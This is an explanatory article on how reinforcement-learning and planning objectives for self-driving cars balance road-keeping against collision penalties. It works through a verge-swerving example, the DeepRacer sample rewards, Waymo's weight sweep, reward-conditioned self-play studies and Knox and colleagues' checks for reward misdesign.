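# Weighting road keeping against collision avoidance in the objectives of self-driving cars

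## How is a driving goal turned into numbers?

A self-driving car's driving policy is a function that takes what the car observes and outputs, many times a second, how far to turn the wheels and how hard to brake or accelerate. Nobody can write down the right response to every situation on the road, so engineers usually write an objective, a formula that scores driving, and then look for a policy that scores well.

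Nearly every such formula includes a road term, which penalises leaving the lane or the road, and a collision term, which penalises hitting another object or coming close to one. For most of a journey the same driving satisfies both. They conflict when something blocks the lane and the only free space is outside it. What the car does then depends on the weight of each term, which an engineer has typically set by hand in advance.

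### Rewards, costs and weights

Much of the published work on these formulas comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use the open-source simulator CARLA and describes the basic loop. At each time step, the car observes the state of the scene, the policy selects an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward, a single number for how good that step was. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so a cost of 5 is the same as a reward of −5.

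An episode is one simulated drive, which ends when the car reaches its goal, the time limit runs out or the drive is stopped early. Training pushes the policy towards the largest total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number just below 1. With the fairly common setting of γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty five seconds ahead counts about 60 per cent as much as the same penalty now.

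Driving has several aims and the reward is one number, so the designer has to combine them. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the formulas they examined simply add the terms up. Others multiply each term by a weight first:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

A plain sum weights the aims through the size of its terms. If a collision scores −200 and a metre of progress scores 1, the designer has given collisions a weight of 200, even if the formula has no symbol for it. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they object that a plain sum encodes no priority among the aims. They come close to acknowledging these implicit weights when they remark that a hand-picked collision penalty is hard to interpret, since its effect depends on the size of every other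 reward and penalty in the formula.

### Training, copying and planning

In reinforcement learning, the objective shapes the policy during training and can then be discarded, because the finished car runs only the policy. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by self-play, in which one policy drives all the controlled cars in a scene. The traffic scenes came from a dataset recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. At first the cars moved at random and hit each other and the road edges. After two billion steps, which took a day on a single graphics processor, they reached their goals in more than 99 per cent of cases.

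Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving, so it needs no weights for road keeping and collision avoidance. The policy learns whatever trade-off people make between the two from the recordings, where it is never stated. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) point out in *Beyond Policy Support* that the policy also learns people's mistakes, because nothing in the method pushes it to drive better than its examples. It can also drive worse than they do. Cornelisse and colleagues cite the two leading entries in a 2024 contest for realistic simulated traffic, whose cars collided in 5 to 6 per cent of scenarios and left the road in 6 to 12 per cent, although the human drivers in the data rarely or never did either.

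A car that plans by cost evaluates its objective while driving. Its computer generates candidate paths for the next few seconds, adds up the cost of each, follows the one with the lowest total and starts again a moment later. Because the weights are applied during planning, an engineer can change them without retraining anything. Abouelazm and colleagues stress that the faults they found in reward formulas also apply to the objective functions of such planners.

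Real systems mix these methods. In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a policy on human drives recorded in a simulator with a gaming steering wheel, then improved it by reinforcement learning. Selim and colleagues trained a policy entirely on recorded drives, using an explicit reward plus a term that keeps the policy near human behaviour.

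### Three boundaries

"Staying on the road" can refer to at least three different lines, and a road term means little until one knows which.

The lane centre is an imaginary line down the middle of the lane. A term that measures distance from it penalizes any drift, including the half metre a careful driver moves over to give a cyclist room. The lane marking is the painted line. A term based on it penalizes every crossing, even a lane change into empty space, but not the car's position within the lane. The road edge is where the surface meant for vehicles stops, at a kerb, a barrier or a strip of grass. A term based only on the edge lets the car use the whole width of the road, including the oncoming side, unless another term penalizes this.

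Cornelisse and colleagues penalize a car for leaving the road or touching its edge, but not for crossing a painted line, since their map data label edges, painted lines and lanes separately. The road term published by Tang and colleagues penalizes running out of the lane, at the same rate whether the car ends up in an empty neighbouring lane or in a field. Selim and colleagues combine a reward factor that shrinks as the car strays from the lane centre with a separate, much larger penalty for leaving the drivable area (the surface that the map marks as open to vehicles) by more than half a metre.

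### The verge example

Suppose a car is driving along a country road when an obstacle appears in its lane, with no room to pass on the other side. If it brakes in its lane, it has a 20 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle. If it swerves onto the grass verge, the chance of hitting anything falls to 1 per cent, but the car certainly leaves the road. The numbers are illustrative. Call the penalty for a collision Wc and the penalty for leaving the road Wo. The expected cost of each manoeuvre is the penalty multiplied by its probability:

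- braking costs 0.20 Wc
- swerving costs 0.01 Wc + Wo

The car swerves only if 0.01 Wc + Wo is less than 0.20 Wc, that is, only if Wo is below 0.19 Wc. When Wc is 100, braking carries an expected penalty of 20. If the road penalty Wo is 10, swerving carries an expected penalty of 11, so the car swerves onto the grass. If Wo is 30, the expected penalty for swerving rises to 31, so the car stays in its lane and brakes, accepting a 20% chance of a crash when swerving would have reduced it to 1%.

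Only the ratio of Wo to Wc affects the car's choice. Multiplying both penalties by ten changes nothing, since both costs rise tenfold. The ratio is the drop in crash probability that the car must gain before it will leave the road. At a ratio of 0.1, the car leaves the road only if doing so cuts its crash probability by more than ten percentage points. At a ratio of 1 or above, it never leaves the road, because no probability can fall by more than 1.

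The example is deliberately simple. It treats all collisions alike, assumes nobody is on the verge, and leaves out the other terms of a real objective. If the objective also rewards progress towards a destination, the size of the two penalties matters as well as their ratio, because both are weighed against the benefit of driving at all. The example also assumes that the designer will accept a finite penalty for leaving the road. Some designers instead make either road keeping or collision avoidance a hard constraint, which no plan may break whatever it would gain.

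### Why printed weights mislead

Comparing the ratios of numbers in different papers doesn't show which team cares more about collisions, and the choices below show why. The second row is a formula, labelled f1, that Tang and colleagues took from earlier work by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka. In their own experiments, Tang and colleagues use a longer version that adds penalties for closing in on other vehicles.

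| Source | Collision penalty | Road penalty | Boundary for the road penalty | How the penalty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.75 | road edge | per event; the drive continues |
| f1 in Tang and colleagues | 200 | 1 | lane | collision penalty when one occurs; road penalty at every step outside |
| Selim and colleagues | 5 | 5 | drivable area, by more than 0.5 m | once per 3.2-second plan, for either failure or both |

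In the verge example, the values 0.75 and 0.75 give a ratio of 1, so the car brakes. Under f1, the penalty for braking is 0.20 × 200, or 40 points, while the penalty for swerving is 2 points plus one for every step spent out of the lane. The car therefore swerves if it can get back within 37 steps and brakes if it would need 39 or more. The ratio of 200 to 1 strongly favors avoiding a collision when the swerve is brief, but this preference weakens with every step the car stays out of the lane.

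f1 also adds one point per step for each metre per second of forward speed, up to a desired speed of 8 metres per second. Above that speed, a penalty of 10 applies. A car travelling at 8 metres per second outside its lane gains 8 points a step for speed and loses 1 for leaving the lane. The penalty for a collision equals the speed reward from 25 steps at 8 metres per second. The road penalty is small compared with the speed term, so its effect can't be judged from the "1" alone.

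In the third row, a plan scores −5 whether it leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, hits something, or does both. Either failure also cancels any reward that would have followed. Swerving deep onto the verge therefore guarantees the loss, while braking carries a one-in-five chance of it, so the car brakes. It would still brake if the chance of a crash in the lane were 90 per cent. Selim and colleagues apply softer penalties nearer the edge, with a first threshold at 0.3 metres, so the calculation is different for a car that only has to put its wheels slightly over the line.

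Some collision penalties also grow with speed. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise the fixed penalty because it treats a slow bump like a fast crash into a pedestrian, and they describe an alternative equal to x × (speed² + 0.5), where x is a constant. In the verge example, suppose a car that brakes and still hits the obstacle does so at 3 metres per second, while one that swerves and hits something does so at 10. The collision penalties are then 9.5x and 100.5x. The expected penalty is 0.20 × 9.5x, or 1.9x, for braking and about 1.0x plus Wo for swerving, so the car swerves only if Wo is below roughly 0.9x. If every collision carried the 10-metres-per-second penalty, the limit would be about 19x. Making the penalty depend on speed therefore reduces the largest road penalty at which the car will still swerve about twentyfold, even though the weights are unchanged.

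An objective can discourage collisions without penalizing them directly. Cornelisse and colleagues describe a design with no collision penalty, in which the simulator removes a car from the scene as soon as it collides. The car then loses its chance of the reward for reaching the goal, and that loss is enough to teach it to avoid collisions. Comparing two objectives therefore requires knowing when an episode ends as well as what the formula contains.

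### A worked case: the DeepRacer reward

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, teaches reinforcement learning with DeepRacer, a model race car whose users write their own reward function and train the car in simulation. According to AWS's training guide, turning too sharply at high speed can take the car off the track, while not turning enough may fail to clear an obstacle.

Its sample functions show two of the boundaries. One rewards the car for staying near the centre line, with 1 point a step within a tenth of the track's width from the centre, 0.5 within a quarter, 0.1 within half and 0.001 beyond that. Another rewards it for staying within the borders, with 1 point a step when it is at least 5 centimetres inside them and 0.001 otherwise, so the car can choose its own line through a bend.

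The example for driving among obstacles combines a road term and a collision term:

reward = 0.001 + 1.0 × lane + 4.0 × avoid

Despite its name, the lane term concerns the track's outer borders. It equals 1 when all four wheels are on the track and the car's centre is at least 5 centimetres inside the border, and 0.001 otherwise. The avoid term starts at 1 and falls only if the next object ahead is on the same side of the centre line as the car: to 0.5 when the object is closer than 0.8 metres, to 0.2 below 0.5 metres, and to 0.001 below 0.3 metres, where a comment in the code reads "Likely crashed". Working through the cases gives these totals per step:

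| Next object ahead | Inside the borders | Outside the borders |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.8 m away, or on the other side of the centre line | 5.001 | 4.002 |
| same side, 0.5 to 0.8 m | 3.001 | 2.002 |
| same side, 0.3 to 0.5 m | 1.801 | 0.802 |
| same side, under 0.3 m | 1.005 | 0.006 |

A car scores higher off the track with nothing near it (4.002) than on the track with an object 0.7 metres ahead (3.001). It gets the full 5.001 if it stays on the track and crosses to the other side of the centre line, however close the object is. A car whose centre is just over the line therefore loses no points for scraping past an obstacle.

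AWS says the example gives the obstacle term more weight to try to avoid crashes. But if a collision counts as the full loss on the obstacle term, a weighting of four to one is still too low to make the car swerve in the verge example. The car can lose at most 0.999 on the lane term and 3.996 on the obstacle term, a ratio of 0.25, and swerving requires a ratio below 0.19. Braking would lose the car about 0.80 and swerving about 1.04, so this car too would stay in its lane and brake. It would swerve only if the obstacle term had a weight above about 5.3.

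That comparison covers a single step, but rewards add up over a whole drive. AWS lists both a crash and going off the track as statuses that end an episode. A car that leaves the track for a clear spot collects 4.002 and then nothing more, while one that stays on the track 0.4 metres behind an object collects 5.403 over three steps and can continue. Ending the episode early therefore acts as a second penalty for leaving the road, which is not in the formula and grows with how much of the drive is left.

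The formula also lacks any term for speed or progress. A car standing still on a clear stretch of track receives 5.001 at every step, the same as a car driving a perfect lap. If the simulator ended the episode when a car stood still, the car would stop receiving this reward, but the reward function contains no such rule. AWS's *create a model* page gives the aim of the object-avoidance race as the fastest lap that avoids the objects, and the formula measures only the avoidance. Other AWS samples do reward movement. One halves the reward below 1 metre per second, and another adds 10 points at every hundredth step if the car is ahead of schedule for a 300-step lap.

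Other designers deal with the parked car in different ways. In f1, a stationary car gets nothing from the speed term and loses 0.1 at every step, a penalty that Tang and colleagues say is meant to stop the car from standing still. A moving car loses the same 0.1 per step, so the penalty affects the comparison between the two only when their episodes differ in length. Selim and colleagues calculate the reward at each step by multiplying progress along the route by factors for lane position, speed, comfort and the like, so a car that makes no progress earns nothing, however well centred it is. Under the weights of Cornelisse and colleagues, a parked car also scores zero unless it is already at its goal, yet they warn that cars can learn to freeze. Early in training, a car that moves at random hits things far more often than it reaches its goal, so standing still at zero is the best result it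 has found.

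## What changes when the weights change?

In the verge example, raising the road penalty from 10 to 30 makes the car stop instead of swerve. A trained policy has to handle thousands of different situations, and nobody can tell from the formula alone how new weights will change its driving across them. Researchers therefore train policies under different weights and count the failures.

### Waymo's weight sweep

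*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale test at Waymo, which used more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The paper is now four years old, and its research system drove only in simulation, so it is evidence about weights rather than about today's robotaxis.

Their policy, BC-SAC, learned from two signals at once: a score for matching the recorded drivers and a reward for avoiding trouble. Because imitation already supplied habits such as keeping to a lane, Lu and colleagues limited the reward to two terms and added them together:

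collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − e, kept between −2 and 0

Here d is the gap in metres between the car and the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance in metres from the car to the nearest road edge, negative while the car is on the road and positive once it is off. Both penalties therefore start a metre before contact or the edge. Such a margin is a guidance term, which rewards behaviour because it is thought to help, not because it is wanted in itself (the literature calls this reward shaping). The margin did help, as the policy failed more often when the team replaced the graded penalties with a flat −1 for each safety event.

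With both weights at 1, the formulas give the penalties below. The arithmetic is not in the study.

| Position of the car | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m from another vehicle | 0.5 |
| touching another vehicle | 1 |
| 0.5 m inside the road edge | 0.5 |
| at the road edge | 1 |
| 1 m or more beyond the road edge | 2 |

Equal weights therefore do not give the two objectives equal priority, because a car standing on the grass loses twice as much at every step as a car pressed against another vehicle. The formula also does not include the severity of a crash. The distance between closest points cannot fall below zero, so on a literal reading a deep overlap receives the same penalty of 1 per step as a scrape, at any speed.

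Lu and colleagues do not state whether a collision ends the simulated drive. This matters because their reward never rises above zero. If the drive continues, the total penalty for a crash grows with the time spent in contact. If the drive ends, the car avoids all later penalties, so crashing can limit its total penalty. In the design without a collision penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues describe, removing the car after a collision has the opposite effect, because the car loses a reward it could still have earned.

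In the sweep, the team varied the two weights so that they always added up to 2.0, and a balanced split produced the fewest failures. Ignoring discounting, touching a vehicle and standing a metre off the road are penalised equally when the collision weight is about 1.33 and the off-road weight is about 0.67. If contact with the obstacle would last as long as the trip across the grass, the car in the verge example would swerve only with a collision weight above 1.83, which is close to one end of the sweep.

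Discounting pushes the car further towards braking. The team set the discount factor γ at 0.92, and the recordings have 15 samples a second. If the simulator ran at the same rate, a penalty one second ahead counted for only 29 per cent of its full value. A swerving car reaches the grass before it would have reached the obstacle, so the road penalty counts almost in full while the collision penalty is steeply discounted.

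The result of the sweep also depends on how the team counted failures. A segment failed if the car touched anything or left the drivable area at any step, and both events counted the same. Such a measure will tend to favour weights that give the two events similar importance. If the team had counted a crash as ten times worse than a wheel on the verge, a different split might have scored best. The sweep used only a tenth of the harder training data, but it does show that pushing one weight towards zero is a poor choice for a designer who wants to avoid both events.

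### What the reward bought and what it cost

The team compared BC-SAC with two imitation methods, BC and MGAIL, and with SAC, which uses reinforcement learning alone and learns only from the reward. BC copies the recorded action in each recorded situation, while MGAIL trains in the simulator to make its whole drives resemble human ones. A separate classifier ranked the segments by how likely Waymo's own planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, and the team trained all the policies below on the hardest tenth.

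| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method and 40 per cent less often than reinforcement learning alone. Across all segments, MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC, though the gap is about the size of the variation between training runs. The reward therefore improved safety little in ordinary traffic, and it reduced the distance driven. BC-SAC covered 12 per cent less road than the human drivers, and SAC 29 per cent less. A reward made up only of penalties does not reward a car for making progress. Adding a small progress reward recovered much of the distance without a major rise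 in failures, while a large one made the driving worse.

The kinds of failure changed too. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by hand. They report a sample of 80 scenarios, and their counts add up to 40 for each method.

| Failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| clips something at its side while moving | 8 | 16 |
| drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| leaves the road | 2 | 8 |
| enters another lane wrongly and collides | 7 | 0 |
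| runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 |
| another vehicle hits it after it departs from the recording | 15 | 6 |

Off-road failures fell from 8 to 2, as one would expect from a policy penalised for leaving the road. Bad-lane collisions rose from none to 7. The reward has no lane term, so a car is not penalised for entering the next lane until another vehicle is within a metre, but it is penalised for coming within a metre of the road edge. A car that follows these incentives moves away from the kerb and towards neighbouring vehicles. This explanation is inferred from the formulas. The study reports only that BC-SAC gets no explicit reward for obeying traffic rules and that a few failures result from this. The sample is small, but if bad-lane collisions were equally common under both methods, all seven would occur under the same method in only about one in 85 samples. The off-road difference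 is weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance in about one in 11.

The result in the last row is partly due to the simulator. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not react, so they were liable to hit a car from behind if it drove more slowly than the original driver. On a real road, they would have braked.

### Making the weights an input

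A sweep of this kind is slow because every setting requires training a new policy. Reward conditioning avoids this by giving the policy the reward weights as an input. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new weights for every car. It scores the car by those weights and passes them to the network along with the car's view of the road. One network learns to drive under the whole range of weights, so an engineer can later change its driving style by entering different ones, without retraining.

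Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, varied the weights at Apple using a simulator called Gigaflow. One network of six million parameters controlled up to 150 road users in each simulated world. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The reward covered reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, obeying signals and driving smoothly. Each road user had its own random weights for these terms. Some cars drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

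Varying the weights helps train the policy as well as allowing a choice of driving style. Each car receives its own weights but not those of the cars around it, so the policy has to handle nearby cars that receive almost no penalty for crashing. *Pictura* (2026), a later simulator in the same style, also resamples most of its reward weights at every episode reset.

Gigaflow's best-known figure is an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. The team got this result by setting every road user's weights to put safety first, reducing the random noise in the cars' movements, and letting the policy act more often. For reference, they mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but those drivers shared real roads with both careful and reckless people.

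The same network also beat specialist policies on three driving benchmarks that weight their scores very differently. CARLA's score penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan's has no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress. Weights may matter less to a policy that drives well enough to seldom face a choice between two penalties. On the third benchmark, Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In the others, either the car was already in a collision when the scenario began, typically with a pedestrian, or a benchmark-controlled car made a crash unavoidable, for instance by swerving into the policy's car.

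### Where a weight stops mattering

Measurements of what a single weight does come from Estonia. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, set out to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, the city where they hope to run the policy in a real car. The map has 436 kilometres of drivable lanes. Each episode places 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres wide and lasts 20 to 40 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. A tenth of the vehicles start parked, and the simulator adds stationary cars and pedestrians on fixed paths. These are the main reward terms, with speed in metres per second and C standing for the weight:

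| Event or behaviour | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | fixed |
| hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed) | 0 to 1 |
| hitting the road border | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed) | 0 to 1 |
| crossing a red light's stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| accelerating or braking above 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| straying from the lane centre | about −C per step at 1 m | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |

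The ranges make the road border far more important than the lane. Even at the highest lane weight, a car one metre off-centre loses only about 0.024 points a second, so it takes about ten seconds to lose the value of one waypoint. A car that hits the border at 10 metres per second with C at 0.5 loses the value of four waypoints at once.

The car would lose even more in that crash, because a weight of 0.5 or above also ends its drive when it hits the thing the weight concerns. A car with a collision weight of 0.49 takes a penalty for hitting another vehicle and drives on. At 0.51, the penalty is 4 per cent larger and the car also loses all its remaining waypoints, which can be worth up to 2 points.

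If weights were drawn at random, some cars in Tartu would swerve in the verge example and others would brake. When speeds are equal and the drive continues after either event, a car swerves if its border weight is below 0.19 times its collision weight, as it is for about one car in ten. If instead four waypoints lie ahead, the car is moving slowly, and the rule about ending the drive applies, cars with a high collision weight lose more by braking, and the share that swerves rises to about one in five. These proportions follow from the published ranges; the team did not run such a test.

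Sisask and colleagues measured how often cars hit the road border in the last tenth of a training run, sorted by the border weight each car had drawn. Cars with very low weights hit it clearly more often. Above a weight of about 0.25, the rate levelled off, and a car with a weight of 0.3 avoided the border as well as one with a weight of 0.9. The rate stayed flat across 0.5, so the threat of losing the rest of the drive made no visible difference either.

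A weight alters behaviour only when it changes which manoeuvre has the lowest total penalty. In the verge example, every road penalty above 19 leads to the same choice when Wc is 100, so raising it from 30 to 300 has no effect. The team hypothesise that above very low weights, a car gains little from touching the border. Their numbers fit this. At a weight of 0.25 and walking pace, the penalty for a border collision is slightly larger than the 0.25 points for a waypoint, so cutting a corner over the kerb no longer raises the car's score, even when the car reaches a waypoint it would otherwise have missed.

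The remaining border collisions are probably mistakes, and a higher penalty does not prevent mistakes the car is already trying to avoid. The simulator hides each car's tyre grip and varies how strongly it responds to the controls, so a car can misjudge a bend under any weighting. In the benchmark tests, too, the team set every reward weight to its maximum, yet about a third of the 56 failures they examined on Waymax involved the car hitting the road edge, either by driving too close or by swinging its rear into it while turning away. More training or a better model might reduce such errors.

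### One careless driver is enough

Collisions between vehicles followed a different pattern because they involve two sets of weights. Sisask and colleagues found that 49 per cent of these collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1. A tenth of cars are given such a low weight, so about 19 per cent of pairs would include one if cars met at random. Pairs in which both cars had a low collision weight made up 1 per cent of pairs and 8 per cent of collisions. On these figures, a pair with one low-weight car is about 3.6 times as likely to collide as a pair with none, and a pair with two is about 13 times as likely.

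Some of that excess may come from the rules of the simulation. A car with a collision weight below 0.5 stays on the road after a crash and can crash again, while a car with a weight of 0.5 or more is removed. Repeat collisions would inflate the low-weight cars' share even if each encounter were no more dangerous.

When one car had a low collision weight, the weight of the other made little difference. The team suggests, again as a possibility, that this is because avoiding a collision takes both drivers. In their simulator, one driver sometimes can do little alone. The strongest braking available is 4 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop. If another car pulls out 8 metres ahead and stops, the first car cannot brake in time, whatever its collision weight. It will crash unless there is room to steer around the other car.

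Raising the collision weight in one company's cars therefore affects only the crashes that those cars could have prevented. The Gigaflow average of 17.5 years between incidents came from traffic in which every driver had safety-first weights, and the Tartu result is a good reason not to expect the same average in mixed traffic.

### Three drivers from one network

Changing the weights of a finished policy is easy, but the resulting driver may not match the label. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a conditioned network of their own and picked three settings from its range:

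| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Road-edge weight | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Speed below which arriving at the goal counts | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Preferred distance from the lane centre | 0 | 0 | 0.5 m |

In the tests, each driver shared the road with cars run by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard rule-based model that keeps each car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front. The aggressive driver collided and reached its goal most often. The cautious driver reached its goal least often and collided slightly more than the normal one.

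Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic, which can provoke unsafe encounters. That may be right, but the two drivers have identical collision and road-edge weights, so the result cannot show that a higher collision weight backfires. Several other settings differ. For instance, the cautious driver aims half a metre to one side of the lane centre, which could bring it closer to other vehicles. Telling the explanations apart would require an experiment that changed one setting at a time.

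The ratio of the two weights is the same in all three columns, but the drivers would not all act the same way in the verge example. The collision penalty in this reward is the weight plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, whatever the weight. At 10 metres per second, the aggressive driver loses 1.2 points for a crash and 0.2 for leaving the road. Its expected penalty is 0.24 for braking and 0.21 for swerving, so on penalties alone it swerves. The normal driver loses 4 points for a crash and 3 for leaving the road. Its expected penalty is 0.8 for braking and 3.04 for swerving, so it stays in its lane. The simulator also removes any car that leaves the drivable area, and that car loses the 1 point for reaching its goal. With this loss included, the aggressive driver would brake instead.

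### More terms, different traffic

The same team also tested whether adding reward terms makes driving safer, by training two policies with fixed weights. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the complex one added comfort, lane alignment, lane centring and several smaller terms. Both policies had very few at-fault collisions in traffic controlled by the self-play policy, but many more among IDM cars, even after 100 billion steps of training. The gap was wider for the complex reward, but that reward also raised the collision and road-edge weights from 0.5 to 3.0, so it is unclear whether the extra terms or the larger penalties were responsible.

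For the simple-reward policy the type of traffic made an enormous difference. In 1,000 scenarios chosen for dense interaction, it caused these shares of at-fault collisions:

| Surrounding traffic | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|
| the self-play policy | 0.5% |
| aggressive drivers | 0.9% |
| normal drivers | 3.4% |
| IDM cars | 4.0% |
| cautious drivers | 5.9% |
| replayed human drives, which cannot react | 21.2% |

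Aggressive traffic was safer for this policy than cautious traffic, which seems to contradict the Tartu finding about careless drivers. But the Tartu figures include every collision between two cars, while the figures here include only those the tested policy caused. Another likely reason for the difference is that the aggressive drivers, with low penalties and almost no lane terms, behave more like the cars the simple-reward policy encountered in training than the cautious drivers do. A policy's collision rate under a given set of weights therefore depends partly on how the other cars drive.

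Leaving out the lane terms had a clearer effect. Among IDM cars, the simple-reward policy reached its goal in 80 per cent of the dense scenarios, against 25 per cent for PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes. But it pointed within 15 degrees of the lane direction only 66 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for PDM. Its reward, like BC-SAC's four years earlier, did not encourage lane keeping, and it had no human recordings to learn it from.

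With conditioning, designers don't have to choose a single weighting. But Distelzweig and colleagues point out that designers must still choose the range from which the simulator draws the weights, and that Gigaflow needed an enormous amount of training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call extensive reward engineering and randomisation brittle and labour-intensive.

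### Changes that the score does not show

Adding terms to the reward sometimes changes what the network picks up from the scene while barely changing its test score. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies that had the same architecture and training data but different rewards. The basic reward subtracted 1 point for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. The minimal reward added 0.2 for progress and a penalty of 0.2 for leaving the planned route. The complete reward added small terms for comfort and speeding, plus a penalty of up to 0.2 that grows as the time to a collision drops below 1.5 seconds. The three policies scored 96.7, 97.3 and 97.4 per cent on the benchmark's accuracy measure.

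The network in each policy has an attention layer, which assigns shares, adding up to 100 per cent, to the pieces of information it receives. The researchers added up those shares by type:

| Share of attention | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| planned route | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| road geometry | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| other road users | not reported | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Rewarding progress drew attention to the route. Adding the time-to-collision penalty and related terms shifted some attention back to the road and other road users, although the weights on collisions and on leaving the road stayed at 1 throughout. Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that the complete policy's attention to other road users was 151 per cent higher on average, even when no danger was near. That average covers only the 16 scenarios in which attention was higher, and excludes 10 in which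 it was unchanged or lower. The overall attention shares of 5.6 and 4.2 per cent imply a much smaller effect.

The figures for the basic policy come from three scenarios, compared with 50 for each of the others. The attention analysis used one trained network per reward, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. The researchers acknowledge that a large share of attention does not prove that the information receiving it decided how the car drove. They recommend using the method alongside safety tests to check whether a reward term has had its intended effect on the network.

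## How much crash risk does a set of weights accept?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks for faults in an objective. Two of them show how much crash risk the objective accepts. These two need only the total scores of a few imagined drives, so a designer can do them with pen and paper before training starts.

### The parked car

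The first check compares a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash. An objective that gives the crash the higher score is therefore faulty.

Suppose an objective gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts C points for a collision. On a 10 km trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − C, and a car that stays parked scores 0. If C is 3, the car that crashes scores 2 points more than the parked car, because it earned more points before the collision than the penalty takes away.

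### From scores to kilometres

An objective that passes this check may still accept a great many crashes. The second check adds a third drive, one that reaches the destination, and finds the mix of completed and crashed drives that scores the same as staying parked:

score(parked) = p × score(completed) + (1 − p) × score(crashed)

Here p is the share of drives that succeed. The crash rate at which the two sides are equal is the indifference point. If the car crashes less often than that, driving scores higher than parking. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

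kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips for each crashed one, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. With 1 point per kilometre and a 10 km trip, the algebra is short:

0 = 10p + (1 − p)(5 − C)

p / (1 − p) = (C − 5) / 10

kilometres per collision = ((C − 5) / 10 + 0.5) × 10 = C

The break-even crash rate does not depend on the length of the trip. It is one crash every 100 km with a penalty of 100, and one every 1,000 km with a penalty of 1,000. Discounting does not change this rate if the risk is the same at every step, because it shrinks the reward and the expected penalty equally.

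Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This objective gives 1 point for a kilometre of progress, so its collision penalty would need to be 829,000 points to match that average.

If the designer raises the collision penalty that far but leaves the road penalty at 10, the car in the verge example would swerve onto the grass to cut its crash probability by as little as one in 83,000. To keep the old ratio of 0.1, the designer would have to raise the road penalty to 82,900. By the same algebra, the car would then accept one trip onto the verge every 82,900 km, provided the drive continues afterwards. A designer can therefore set each weight by choosing how many kilometres should pass between events of that kind, and these two choices determine the ratio.

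### Nine published objectives

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. They had enough information to do the calculation for nine of the ten. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. When a paper did not give the trip length or speed, they assumed a value, usually 1 km for the length and a speed that earned a high reward.

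| Task and year | Crashed halfway | Parked | Completed | Km per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | fails the first check |
| town driving in CARLA, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | fails the first check |
| racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | fails the first check |
| highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | fails the first check |
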